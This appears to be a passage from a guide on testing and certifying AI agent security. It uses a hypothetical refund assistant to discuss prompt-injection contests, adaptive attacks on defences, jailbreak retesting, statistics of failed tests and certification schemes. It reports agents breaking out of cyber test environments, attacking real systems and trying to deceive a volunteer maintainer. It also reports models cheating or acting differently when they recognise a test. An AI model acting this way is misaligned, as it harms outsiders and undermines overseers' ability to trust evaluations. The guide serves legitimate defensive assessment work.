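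| Kind of defence | How it is supposed to work | Result of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching) | Mark the trusted text, or repeat the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% success |
| Training on known attacks (MetaSecAlign) | The model learns to ignore hostile instructions | 96% success |
| Separate filters (four products) | A second model looks for attacks | Above 90% against three, 71% against the fourth |
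| A hidden check (MELON) | Run the model again without the user's request and see whether it takes the same action | 76% success, or 95% when the attacker knew how the check worked |

The fixed attacks that come with AgentDojo had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the defences in the first row and 2% against MetaSecAlign. MELON shows why testers should know the design of what they are attacking. It runs the model a second time without the user's request, on the reasoning that the outside text must have caused any action the model still takes. Once the attacking program had a description of this check, it soon produced text that triggered no suspicious action during the second run.

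Nasr and colleagues also held an online contest with more than 500 people. On a selection of the defences and scenarios, the contestants as a group succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The comparison is from 2025, and automated attackers have probably improved since. It also compares hundreds of people with one program, so it doesn't show that a typical tester would beat it.

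These results are for strong attackers. The attacking programs had plenty of computing power, and some could see a filter's confidence score, which a fraudster emailing the refund shop could not. The percentages also come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences. But they show that the original near-zero figures were poor evidence of security. Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having against unskilled attackers. The shop could reasonably buy one, as long as the $200 limit does not depend on it.

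### What a large contest adds

Newer models are harder to hijack, but attackers can still do it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes, run by Gray Swan and sponsored by AISI and several developers. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models, of which 8,648 (roughly 3%) succeeded.

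An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent did something harmful and its reply to the user showed no sign of it. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email, and a marketing message contains a hidden instruction to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the reply revealed any sign of it.

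Contestants hijacked every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 0.5% figure can understate Opus 4.5's vulnerability, because contestants hijacked it at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted. They hijacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

The gap between CAISI's 81% and the contest's 0.5% doesn't measure how much safer models became, because CAISI tested its best finished attack, while the contest's figure includes every failed attempt on the way to a success. Dziemian and colleagues later compared the models more fairly by rerunning 2,679 of the successful attacks on all of them. Only 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5, compared with 53% on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B.

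The reruns also showed that attacks transfer mostly in one direction. Those that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, though the exact percentages are uncertain because there were only 44 such attacks. None of the attacks that had beaten the Qwen model worked on Opus 4.5. A tester who develops attacks on a cheap model and then tries them on a strong one will therefore probably find little, and may wrongly conclude that the strong model is secure.

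Some attacks worked across scenarios and models with hardly any changes. One family of 63 nearly identical attacks, based on the false claim that the agent was inside a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends contests particularly for models that already resist well-known attacks, because a fixed test can reveal little more about them.

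The contestants had advantages that a real attacker would lack. They could read the whole conversation before writing their attack, and they knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take. But they had only one turn to hijack it. Most of the models ran without their "thinking" mode, and developers have since replaced the leading ones. Gray Swan plans to repeat the contest every quarter with new scenarios.

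Contests are slow to organise, so Gray Swan has also tried to automate its contestants' skill. For the test of Beam in November 2026, it used Shade, a program it had trained on many attack strategies, including some from its contests. Shade is more flexible than a fixed suite because it writes new text for each recorded session. But Gray Swan trained it against Claude models, so Shade might do badly against Beam either because Beam is robust or because Shade had learned the weaknesses of a different family of models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* therefore advises caution about comparisons.

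### Repeated attempts and severity

Attackers can try again when an attack fails, so assessors also measure repeated attempts. In a 2025 study, CAISI took five harmful tasks for which its attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. When it tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose to 80%. If every attack had a 57% chance on each try, almost all of them would have succeeded at least once in 25 tries. The lower figure implies that the chances were very uneven, with some attacks failing however often CAISI repeated them and others succeeding after a few tries.

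The number of tries should match how many a real attacker could make. Emails are free to send, so 25 is a small number for the refund assistant. If the shop blocks a customer after three suspicious messages, the tester should leave that rule on for at least part of the test and check whether opening new accounts avoids the block. Each try should start from a clean copy of the assistant so that one doesn't affect the next.

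A success rate does not measure how much harm a success would do. CAISI's five tasks ranged from emailing a stranger a harmless message to stealing a user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. Getting the agent to download and run a malicious program was both easy and serious. Stealing large amounts of data worked less often, but CAISI warned against dismissing it, since one success could do a lot of damage.

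Suppose one attack makes the refund assistant reveal its instructions in 80% of tries, and another makes it send a $199 refund to a stranger in 2%. The second is more urgent, because a thousand emails would get an attacker about $4,000 in refunds. A rare attack that revealed customers' addresses could be even worse, since the shop can sometimes recover money but can't undo the disclosure. When grading a fault, the tester also needs to consider how much skill the attack takes and whether staff would notice it. Two testers may reasonably disagree, so the report should give the reasons for each grade.

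### Repair, retest and disclosure

Fixing a learned behaviour often takes several rounds. From May to August 2025, AISI attacked prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again. The two teams met roughly once a week, and AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to software changes and others to further training of the filters.

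By the end, AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of forbidden requests. But finding them took sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms. OpenAI had turned off account bans for the tests, and says an ordinary user who tried this would probably have been banned. The safeguards had become harder to beat, though this improvement depends on the bans. Someone who spread the work over many accounts might avoid being banned for longer.

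Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that try to detect jailbreaks. The testers found they could get material past an early version by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed it. Anthropic patched this flaw, but it responded to a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful conversations by redesigning part of the safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack.

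A retest should therefore do more than repeat the original attack. If the shop blocks emails that claim a supervisor's approval, the tester should make the same claim in other words and languages. They should also send some honest emails that mention a supervisor, because a hasty repair can block real customers.

Anthropic gave the testers models ranging from one with no defences to one with all of them, so they could develop an attack on the undefended model and then adapt it to each added defence. They also saw the classifiers' scores, which show whether a failed attempt came close, and documents on the design and its known weaknesses. Both companies say this access made the testing more productive, and NIST, to which CAISI belongs, has referred readers to both accounts. The claim is plausible, but neither company reports a comparison with equally skilled testers who lacked the access,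 so it is hard to say how much it helped. A test report should identify the findings that depended on access a criminal would lack.

Testers normally tell the operator about a fault privately and allow time for a repair before they publish. SecureIQLab promises to do this for any previously unknown vulnerability it finds in a vendor's product. If the fault is in the model behind the refund assistant, the shop can't repair it, and the model company's other customers have it too. The contract should let the tester warn the model company, because the shop may otherwise refuse permission later for fear of publicity.

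Dziemian and colleagues shared thousands of working attacks, giving each participating developer the attacks on its own models and giving AISI and CAISI the full set. They published 95 attacks that had worked on the Qwen model but on none of the closed models. Publishing these attacks helps other researchers, but it puts people who run Qwen at more risk than customers of the closed models.

### Tests that reached real targets

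To test whether an AI agent can break into computers, evaluators often give it a simulated network and a hidden piece of text to find, an exercise called capture the flag. In 2026 several such tests led to attacks on real systems.

| Test | What should have contained it | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's evaluation, July | An isolated environment | Agents got out through an unknown vulnerability |
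| Anthropic's evaluations, from April | An outside company's environment, supposedly offline | A configuration error left it connected to the internet |
| Irregular's evaluation of OpenAI models | An environment that was supposedly offline | A configuration error, and a fictional target that shared its name with a real website |
| AISI's evaluation, July | Instructions that named the networks to attack | Agents had internet access but no rules for using it |

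In OpenAI's case, the agents reached Hugging Face's production systems (bne IntelliNews, *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests*, 2026). Willison (2026), who blogs about software and AI, described the break-in as an attempt to get the solutions to the test. METR's later investigation suggested that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. On either account, the agents left the test environment for a reason that came from the test itself.

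OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found the problem in six, or about one in 23,500. The earliest incident dated from April, but Anthropic found it only in July. An evaluator who checks a few hundred transcripts at random would almost certainly miss something this rare, so an automatic alarm on outgoing connections is a better safeguard.

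*Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the instructions described the exercise as a simulation without internet access. A model that accepted this would treat any website it reached as part of the simulation. The models were also running without their usual cyber safeguards. There is good reason to remove these, because a refusal would hide what a model can do, but doing so also removes a layer of protection for everyone outside the test.

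The security firm Irregular made a similar mistake while testing OpenAI's models. It had invented a target whose name happened to belong to a real website. The test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet, so a model attacked the real site through a basic vulnerability, then found and used passwords for it. OpenAI says Irregular also reported related incidents involving other developers, but OpenAI does not name them. When several developers rely on the same assessor's environment, one wrong setting can spoil all their tests.

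AISI connected its agents to the internet so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the exercise involved seven models and two simulated networks. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions that AISI counted, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), so they are not independent failures.

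In the most serious case, Mythos 5 created a GitHub account and tried to trick a volunteer who maintains open-source software into helping with an attack. Willison quotes AISI's technical paper as saying the attempts failed and did no known real-world harm. AISI was unsure how far the model recognised that its targets were real people. The volunteer had not agreed to take part, and AISI could not have agreed on their behalf. GitHub confirmed that the agents had broken its terms of service.

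The runs also interfered with one another. OpenAI explains that GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left in public view. Using separate machines therefore did not isolate the runs, and the results are harder to interpret because one agent had help from another. The evaluation began on 25 July and AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, so the agents may have had three days to act before AISI responded. AISI then contained the activity within about an hour.

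### How testers contain an attack

Like AISI, Anthropic and Irregular tightened their rules after these incidents. Anthropic suspended its cyber evaluations and notified the organisations affected, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it was analysing its own incidents and AISI's. It also plans an independent review with METR. Irregular paused its tests, added safeguards and began writing a guide to running such evaluations safely.

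OpenAI promised to review a list of matters, but that does not establish whether its assessors now work under better rules. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* describes OpenAI using AI models to search its own systems for excessive permissions and unintended connections. This could help find a gap in a test environment before an agent does.

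The refund shop can contain a test fairly cheaply. The testers should attack a copy of the assistant with invented customers, a payment service in test mode and a mail server that accepts outgoing messages but delivers none. Passwords in the copy should work nowhere else. Invented websites and email addresses can use names ending in ".example" or ".test", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can own them. Irregular's fictional target could not have matched a real site if it had used such a name.

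The network should block outside connections, whatever the agent's instructions say. Before starting, the testers should confirm that they can't reach an ordinary website from inside the copy. They can download any tools the agent needs beforehand. If the test needs the internet, the network should allow only a short list of addresses, and someone who can stop the test should watch it. AISI and GitHub had to remove what the agents had left behind, so the shop's testers should record every account they create and every message they plant.

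All this makes the test less realistic. The copy may lack the weekend exemption for staff emails or have an outdated refund limit. Testers can compare the two systems' settings. They can then confirm the most important findings harmlessly on the live system, for example with a $1 refund to their own account, while the manager who knows about the test watches.

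## What does a test that finds nothing prove?

Suppose the testers attack their copy of the refund assistant for two weeks and never get it to send money to a stranger. One refund to a stranger would have disproved the claim that refunds go only to the customer's original payment method, but no number of failed attacks can prove it, because the testers may not have thought of an attack that would work.

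The failures are still some evidence that there is no hole, and the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the testers were to find a hole if there was one. Suppose the shop's manager thought before the test that there was a 50% chance of a serious hole. If a team that would find such a hole four times out of five finds nothing, the chance falls to about 17%. If the team would have found it only one time in ten, the chance falls only to 47%, even though the two teams' reports could be identical. Nobody knows a team's true detection rate, but the shop could estimate it by having a programmer plant ten faults in the copy and counting how many the testers find. The estimate will be too high if planted faults are easier to find than real ones.

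### Herley's argument

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, further concluded from this asymmetry that no observation can refute a claim that something is insecure. To be secure means that certain things will not happen in the future, which nobody can observe. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. This doesn't show that the password is safe, because someone could guess it tomorrow. For the same reason, it doesn't refute the claim that someone will guess it eventually.

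No observation can refute a claim that a measure is necessary for security. To refute the claim that a shop needs a prompt-injection filter to be secure, for example, someone would have to find a secure shop without one, but nobody can observe that a shop is secure. One successful attack on a system that has a measure does, however, refute a claim that the measure is sufficient. Herley concludes that security advice tends to accumulate, because a new attack can justify adding a measure but nothing justifies dropping one.

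Claims that a measure "improves" security are often hard to disprove. If shops with and without a filter lose the same amount to fraud, the filter's defenders can still say it is a backup that nobody has needed yet. Herley compares such backups to lifeboats, which make no difference to passengers unless the ship sinks.

As a solution, he also suggests stating the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference. Vague conditions don't help, because if the claim is about "a sufficiently motivated attacker", one can always say that the attacker who failed wasn't motivated enough. Naming an attacker, a budget and a period works better, though not equally well in every case.

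| Claim about the shop | Could evidence refute it? | Could evidence establish it? |
|---|---|---|
| "The assistant is secure" | Only if people agree on what counts as a breach | No |
| "Nobody with a customer's email account and $5,000 can get a refund sent to a stranger" | Yes, one such attack would | No, because someone else with $5,000 may have a better idea |
| "No stranger received a refund between 1 June and 31 August" | Yes, one such refund would | Yes, if the payment records are complete |
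| "Without the limit on recipients, these testers can get a refund sent to a stranger within a week" | Yes, if they try it on a copy and fail | Yes, if they succeed |

Herley's argument therefore still applies to the second claim, the kind a buyer most wants to rely on. Stating a budget makes the claim easier to refute fairly, and it makes a failed attack more informative if the testers really spent that much, but a real attacker could still spend more. The third claim can be settled, but only because it is about the past. The fourth gives the shop a reason Herley could accept for keeping the limit.

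Programmers may be able to prove some properties of the parts of a system that are conventional software. For example, a proof that the refund code never pays anyone except the original customer would cover inputs that no tester thought of. But the proof would rest on assumptions, such as that nobody has altered the database of customers' payment methods.

A refuted claim can also be repaired. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) proposes that security claims should develop through counterexamples, as the philosopher Imre Lakatos thought mathematical theorems do. For example, the programmer of the spending limit that failed to block "not a number" could improve both the rule and the claim by replacing "block any amount above $200" with "allow only a number between 0 and 200".

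### The arithmetic of no successes

Suppose the testers pick 300 hostile emails at random from a large collection, and none works. If a share *p* of the collection would work, each email fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent emails all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* were 1%, all 300 would fail with probability 0.99^300, or about 4.9%.

Statisticians conventionally look for the success rate *p* at which the probability of no success in *n* independent trials is 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so the 95% upper bound on the success rate is roughly 3/*n*, or 1% for 300 trials. The 95% means that if the true rate were above 1%, fewer than 5% of such tests would find nothing. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 1%, since that also depends on what one had reason to believe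 before the test.

An attack success rate of 1% offers little protection if the attacker can keep trying. With 100 independent tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

| Tests, all failed | Success rate they leave open | Attacker's chance at that rate with 100 tries | With 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
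| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% |

To keep the attacker's overall chance below 5% with the same confidence, the testers need about 58 failed tests for every try the attacker can make. That is more than 5,800 tests for an attacker who can send 100 emails. Limiting the tries may take less work. A fraudster who gets only three tries, each with a 1% chance of success, has about a 3% chance overall, if the shop can stop them from opening new accounts.

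The trials also have to be independent. If the testers send ten emails 30 times each, they have 300 results but perhaps only ten independent trials, because an email that fails once may always fail. If all ten trials fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%. When CAISI repeated its attacks, some kept failing and others succeeded after a few tries, which suggests that 300 such results are usually worth more than ten independent trials but less than 300.

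### Attackers search for the exceptions

Even with 300 independent trials, the 1% bound holds only for emails picked from the same collection in the same way. Suppose one wording in 10,000 makes the assistant pay every time. A random sample of 300 would miss it 97% of the time. A fraudster who finds or buys that wording has no reason to send any other, and would succeed with every email even though the success rate across the testers' collection is only 0.01%.

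Searching for attacks helps in practice. CAISI and AISI designed attacks for one model that far outperformed existing ones. A backdoor that responds to a secret phrase is even harder to find with random emails, because they would almost never contain the phrase.

Adaptive testers behave more like attackers, but the formula doesn't apply to their attempts, because each one builds on the last. Three hundred failed adaptive attempts are better evidence of security than 300 failed random ones, but an assessor can't calculate a success rate from them. The assessor could instead count teams rather than emails. If ten teams, picked at random from the people who might attack the shop, each tried for a week and failed, up to 26% of such teams might still succeed. Getting this down to 1% would take about 300 teams, which no shop could afford, and the teams couldn't be picked at random anyway, because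 nobody has a list of potential attackers.

Companies nevertheless sell statistical assurance about AI. TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, has announced a partnership with QuantPi, whose platform is supposed to describe an AI system's behaviour "with statistical guarantees and defined confidence limits" without access to the model's internals or training data. This is a vendor's claim, and the announcement gives no formula. The partners are starting with robots and industrial machines, where such guarantees could be useful. Boxes in a warehouse aren't chosen to exploit a robot's weaknesses, so a tester can sample them much as the robot will meet them. TÜV SÜD doesn't claim that the guarantees cover attackers, and buyers shouldn't assume that they do.

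### When the model recognises the test

A model may also behave differently because it has detected the test. The precautions used to contain a test, such as invented customers, a payment service in test mode and addresses ending in ".example", make it easier to detect.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment that gave two of Anthropic's models a task with an easy way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% and 53%). The experiment took a couple of days and used only one task, and its author calls the results very tentative. If they hold up, a tester who reveals that the task is a test could record a much lower rate of misbehaviour than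 users would see.

OpenAI's newest evidence points the other way. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models responded to warnings in a test and in similar real programming work, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). All six respected warnings less often in the test, by between 10 and 37 percentage points. What the models believed about the test seems to have mattered. When they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, they respected them 61% of the time. When they thought it was about resisting prompt injection, they respected them 23% of the time, presumably because they took the warning for an attack. The tests only approximately matched the real cases. Models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, according to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026), so the test was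 still useful for comparing them.

An assessor can't correct for a model recognising a test by assuming that recognition always improves its behaviour. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) suggests that a model may instead behave badly because it has noticed that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. Recognition may also have little effect on behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise did. The same paper mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

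Developers have begun to measure how often models recognize tests, but they don't always measure how this affects behavior. In 43% of the automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes Anthropic for not reporting whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Without this information, readers have reason to doubt the results but can't tell which way to adjust them.

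Outside assessors usually have to look in a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognised a test. A model can recognise a test without writing this down, so a transcript that never mentions a test doesn't prove that the model didn't recognise it. The number of recognised tests that assessors count is therefore only a minimum, as *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) acknowledges. This minimum may be becoming less useful. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could alter its visible reasoning on request in 61% of cases, compared with 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

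More realistic tests help. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that models suspected a test about as rarely in simulations built from real use as they did in actual use. But OpenAI has since warned that inconsistencies in simulated tool responses can still reveal the test, and that a setting that fooled one generation of models may not fool the next. The refund shop's testers could insert hostile text into real customer emails, with personal details removed, instead of inventing every email. They should also give more weight to controls outside the model, because software that compares a payment's recipient with the original customer works the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.

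### The next version and the rest of the system

A new version can be better on one security test and worse on another. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that in the company's own tests of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%. But when AISI used a simulation to test whether models would attack targets outside their task, GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. The older GPT-5.5 had completed none in a smaller set of runs, but that result did not hold for the later models.

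The progress on jailbreaks was interrupted in the next pair of models. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as observing "regressions in jailbreak resistance" in them, after which OpenAI adjusted what they refuse.

Test results also depend on how the model is configured. Financial Express reports that GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks fell substantially when AISI told it that anything not specifically listed was out of scope. A finding that names the model but not its configuration therefore omits a factor that can change the result.

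Inferring a system's security from that of its parts is also risky. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of mistake an "abstraction error". Suppose the shop's filter misses 5% of hostile emails and the model obeys 5%. Multiplying the two rates suggests that only one email in 400 gets past both. But if the filter is also a language model, the same wording may work against both. In the worst case, the same 5% of emails get past both, and the true figure is one in 20. The assessor therefore has to test the filter and the model together.

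The error can also make a system look worse than it is if the shop's refund software blocks every request that the model should not have made. Larger systems are also harder to test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that each step from a model to a system to several interacting agents adds sources of variation to the result (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

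### When a finding should expire

Findings that can become false this easily should lapse when their assumptions fail, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. The assumptions to list include the model version, the safety settings and the way users reach the system. Brundage and colleagues also want each certification to define which changes are "material", meaning large enough to require a new evaluation. They want companies to tell auditors about such changes in advance.

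It is hard to decide which changes are material. Accountants have thresholds for this, but Brundage and colleagues admit that AI has no agreed equivalent and that behaviour can shift gradually. For the refund shop, a new model, a new tool or a higher refund limit should clearly count, and a new logo should not. A reworded instruction is harder to judge. AISI's result suggests that a sentence can matter a good deal, though the programmer who changes it may think the change trivial.

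The shop may not know that a condition has failed, because the company that hosts its model could compress or replace the model without notice. Running the same few hundred attacks every night would catch a large change, but not a small one or a weakness to other attacks.

A finding can also go out of date when the system hasn't changed, because attackers have learned something new. It therefore needs an expiry date as well as a list of system changes that would invalidate it. Any date is somewhat arbitrary. Six months would be too long if someone published a strong new attack a week after the finding, so the assessor should also be able to withdraw it early.

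### How to word the finding

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026, updated September 2026) states that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". This is true of every test, so it doesn't help a reader judge a particular one. Brundage and colleagues give a more specific example of a limited conclusion, in which auditors with three weeks and ordinary access to a model found no evidence that it could "reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". Stating the time and access is useful, but a reader would still want to know which version of the model they tested, how hard they tried and what counts as "reliably".

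Assessors should quantify their effort because it varies so much. SecureBio agreed to test Astra for five business days before Astra's release but got only four, according to NPR. A voluntary standard for evaluators says that at least 20 are often necessary. A test that finds nothing should carry less weight after four days than after 20.

An assessor of the refund assistant might be tempted to write:

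> We tested the refund assistant extensively and found it secure against prompt injection.

"Extensively" could mean a day or a year. "Secure" names no attacker, and the sentence doesn't reveal whether the model resisted the attacks or the software behind it stopped the payments. With invented results, a defensible version could read:

> From 2 to 13 November 2026, two testers spent 80 hours each trying to make the refund assistant (release 3.2, with the model and settings in Annex A) send a refund anywhere except to the customer's original payment method. They could send emails as a customer, had read the assistant's instructions and code, and revised their attacks after each failure. They worked on a copy with invented customers, which the model may have recognised as a test. The model requested a forbidden refund in 14 of 600 attempts, but the shop's software blocked all 14, and the testers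 found no way around it. In a separate test, they sent 300 emails picked at random from a collection of known attacks, and none led to a forbidden refund. The 95% upper bound on the success rate for emails picked this way is 1%, but this figure does not apply to new attacks. The testers did not examine the model company's servers, attacks by dishonest employees or the exemption for emails forwarded from staff addresses. An attacker with more time or a better method might succeed. This finding lapses on 13 May 2027, or earlier if the shop changes the model, the assistant's instructions or tools, or the refund software.

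## Which certificates exist, and what does each one certify?

A certificate is much shorter than the paragraph the testers needed to state their findings about the refund assistant. It usually names an organisation, a standard, a scope and an expiry date, which is convenient for a buyer who has 50 suppliers to check. But the buyer has to know what the assessor examined. AI certificates can cover how an organisation manages its work, a set of security controls, a product or a person's knowledge, and a supplier that has earned one kind might fail the others.

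### Management systems

A management system is the set of policies, duties and routines an organisation uses to run part of its work. ISO/IEC 27001 contains requirements for an information security management system, and ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, contains similar ones for an AI management system. Both require an organisation to identify its risks, decide how to treat them, check whether the treatment works and correct what doesn't. The organisation decides how much risk to accept. A company could therefore meet ISO/IEC 42001 while selling an email agent that follows the instructions in 2% of hostile emails, if it had assessed this risk and accepted it for stated reasons.

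To get the certificate, the company first agrees a scope, such as "development and support of the email agent", with a certification body. The body works out how many days the audit will take. Its auditors first read the company's documents to see whether it is ready, then interview staff and sample records to see whether people follow the system. Someone outside the audit team decides whether to issue the certificate, which normally lasts three years. Auditors return at least once a year for a smaller surveillance audit, and they carry out a full audit before the certificate is renewed. The body can suspend or withdraw the certificate, or narrow its scope.

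Most of these steps come from ISO/IEC 17021-1, which applies to certifiers of every kind of management system. ISO/IEC 42006 supplements it for AI with competence requirements for auditors, rules on how long an audit should take, and a template for the certificate. ISO published it only in July 2025, so for about a year and a half certifiers could certify organizations against ISO/IEC 42001 without it. Certificates issued before then are not necessarily worse, but a buyer can ask whether the certifier has since adopted the new rules.

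A buyer should also check that the certifier is accredited, because a firm can issue certificates without accreditation. UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, was still developing accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 after the government published its plans for AI assurance in September 2025. BSI, the national standards body, also sells certification, and its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* now lists accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from UKAS and from American and Dutch bodies.

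### Sets of controls

A SOC 2 examination produces a report, not a certificate. An independent accountant assesses a company's controls under rules from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type II report covers whether they worked over a period, often three to twelve months. It also lists the auditor's tests and any failures, so a reader can learn more from it than from a certificate. It has no expiry date, though customers generally expect a new one each year. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that SOC 2 covers a vendor's general controls but not risks specific to agents.

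HITRUST, an American certification organisation, offers a certificate specifically for AI security. It covers only AI systems in use, so a developer can't get one for a model that nobody has deployed. A company that sends customer reviews to OpenAI's GPT-4o through its own software can qualify, even though it didn't train the model. A job board whose staff paste CVs into a chatbot can't, because another organisation runs the chatbot.

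A company can get HITRUST's AI certificate only together with one of HITRUST's three general security assessments, called e1, i1 and r2 (*HAA 2024-008*, 2024). The e1 has 44 requirements and the i1 has 182. Under version 11.4.0 of HITRUST's framework, the AI certificate adds 41 to 44 requirements for a generative AI system and 27 for a rule-based one. The certificate lasts one year with an e1 or i1 assessment and two years with an r2.

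A company can pass the r2 assessment with some controls missing, because HITRUST (2024) requires only an average score of at least 62 in each area of security. In an area with six requirements, a company that scored 80 on five and zero on the sixth would average about 67. A buyer who cares about a specific control should therefore ask for the detailed report.

HITRUST requires the company to test its AI system, for example by red teaming, before it deploys a new model and at least once a year, and to act on the results. HITRUST's assessor checks a sample of the test reports but does not attack the system, so the certificate is evidence that somebody attacked it, but they may have used only a list of old jailbreaks. For many controls, HITRUST lets companies rely on a certified supplier's assessment, which it calls "inheriting" the control, but not for this one. That makes sense, because tests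 by the company behind the refund assistant's model would not cover the shop's own software.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, runs an assurance programme for AI services called STAR for AI and lists the results in its public STAR Registry. *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes two levels. At Level 1, a supplier answers a questionnaire about its own AI controls and can have software check the answers for an extra badge. Level 2 extends an ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001 or SOC 2 audit to cover the Alliance's list of AI controls. In audits against either ISO standard, the auditors also score how well the organisation manages those controls, according to the Alliance.

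Level 2 has changed since its launch. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2*, the November 2025 version required an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a completed questionnaire and a score from the Alliance's tool. Two suppliers may therefore have earned the same badge with different evidence, depending on the date. Much of that evidence is paperwork. For instance, Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* includes a check on whether the developer has policies for model assurance and tracks their versions.

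AIUC-1 comes closest to certifying resistance to attack. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025 with more than 50 controls. A supplier chooses which agent to certify, and an auditor approved by AIUC studies the system's architecture and gathers evidence. Sensiba, an audit firm with provisional approval, says the evidence must include production code, settings and logs, and that the agent then faces thousands of hostile prompts. AIUC runs these tests itself and issues the certificate.

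AIUC updates the standard every quarter, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, which sells customer-service agents. Two certificates from the same year may therefore follow different versions. AIUC also repeats the technical tests every quarter between annual audits, which is sensible for systems that change so fast. But Zeltser warns that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so a buyer has to ask for the latest quarterly results.

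He also notes that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent". The supplier decides which agent to submit and with which tools, and could leave out the agent that a customer uses. Documents alone can be enough to meet some controls on safety and effects on society. Testing with thousands of prompts may still provide weak evidence if nobody revises them to beat this agent's defences. LatticeFlow AI's summary of the control on attack testing says that it requires qualified outsiders and a recognised list of threats, but sets no maximum success rate for attacks.

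### Products and the EU AI Act

BSI launched three assessments of AI products on 14 October 2026, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. One tests finished applications of language models, such as chatbots and summarisers. It can measure whether answers are correct, consistent with the facts, relevant and free of abuse. These measures would be useful for an application such as GOV.UK Chat, but none of them measures how well it resists an attacker. Customers receive an evaluation of the results.

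Another certificate covers how a company manages the risks of one product. A company that passes gets a certificate that refers to an American framework and an international standard on AI risk, a technical report, and the right to use a BSI mark. This certificate is narrower than ISO/IEC 42001, which covers all or much of an organisation, but both concern management.

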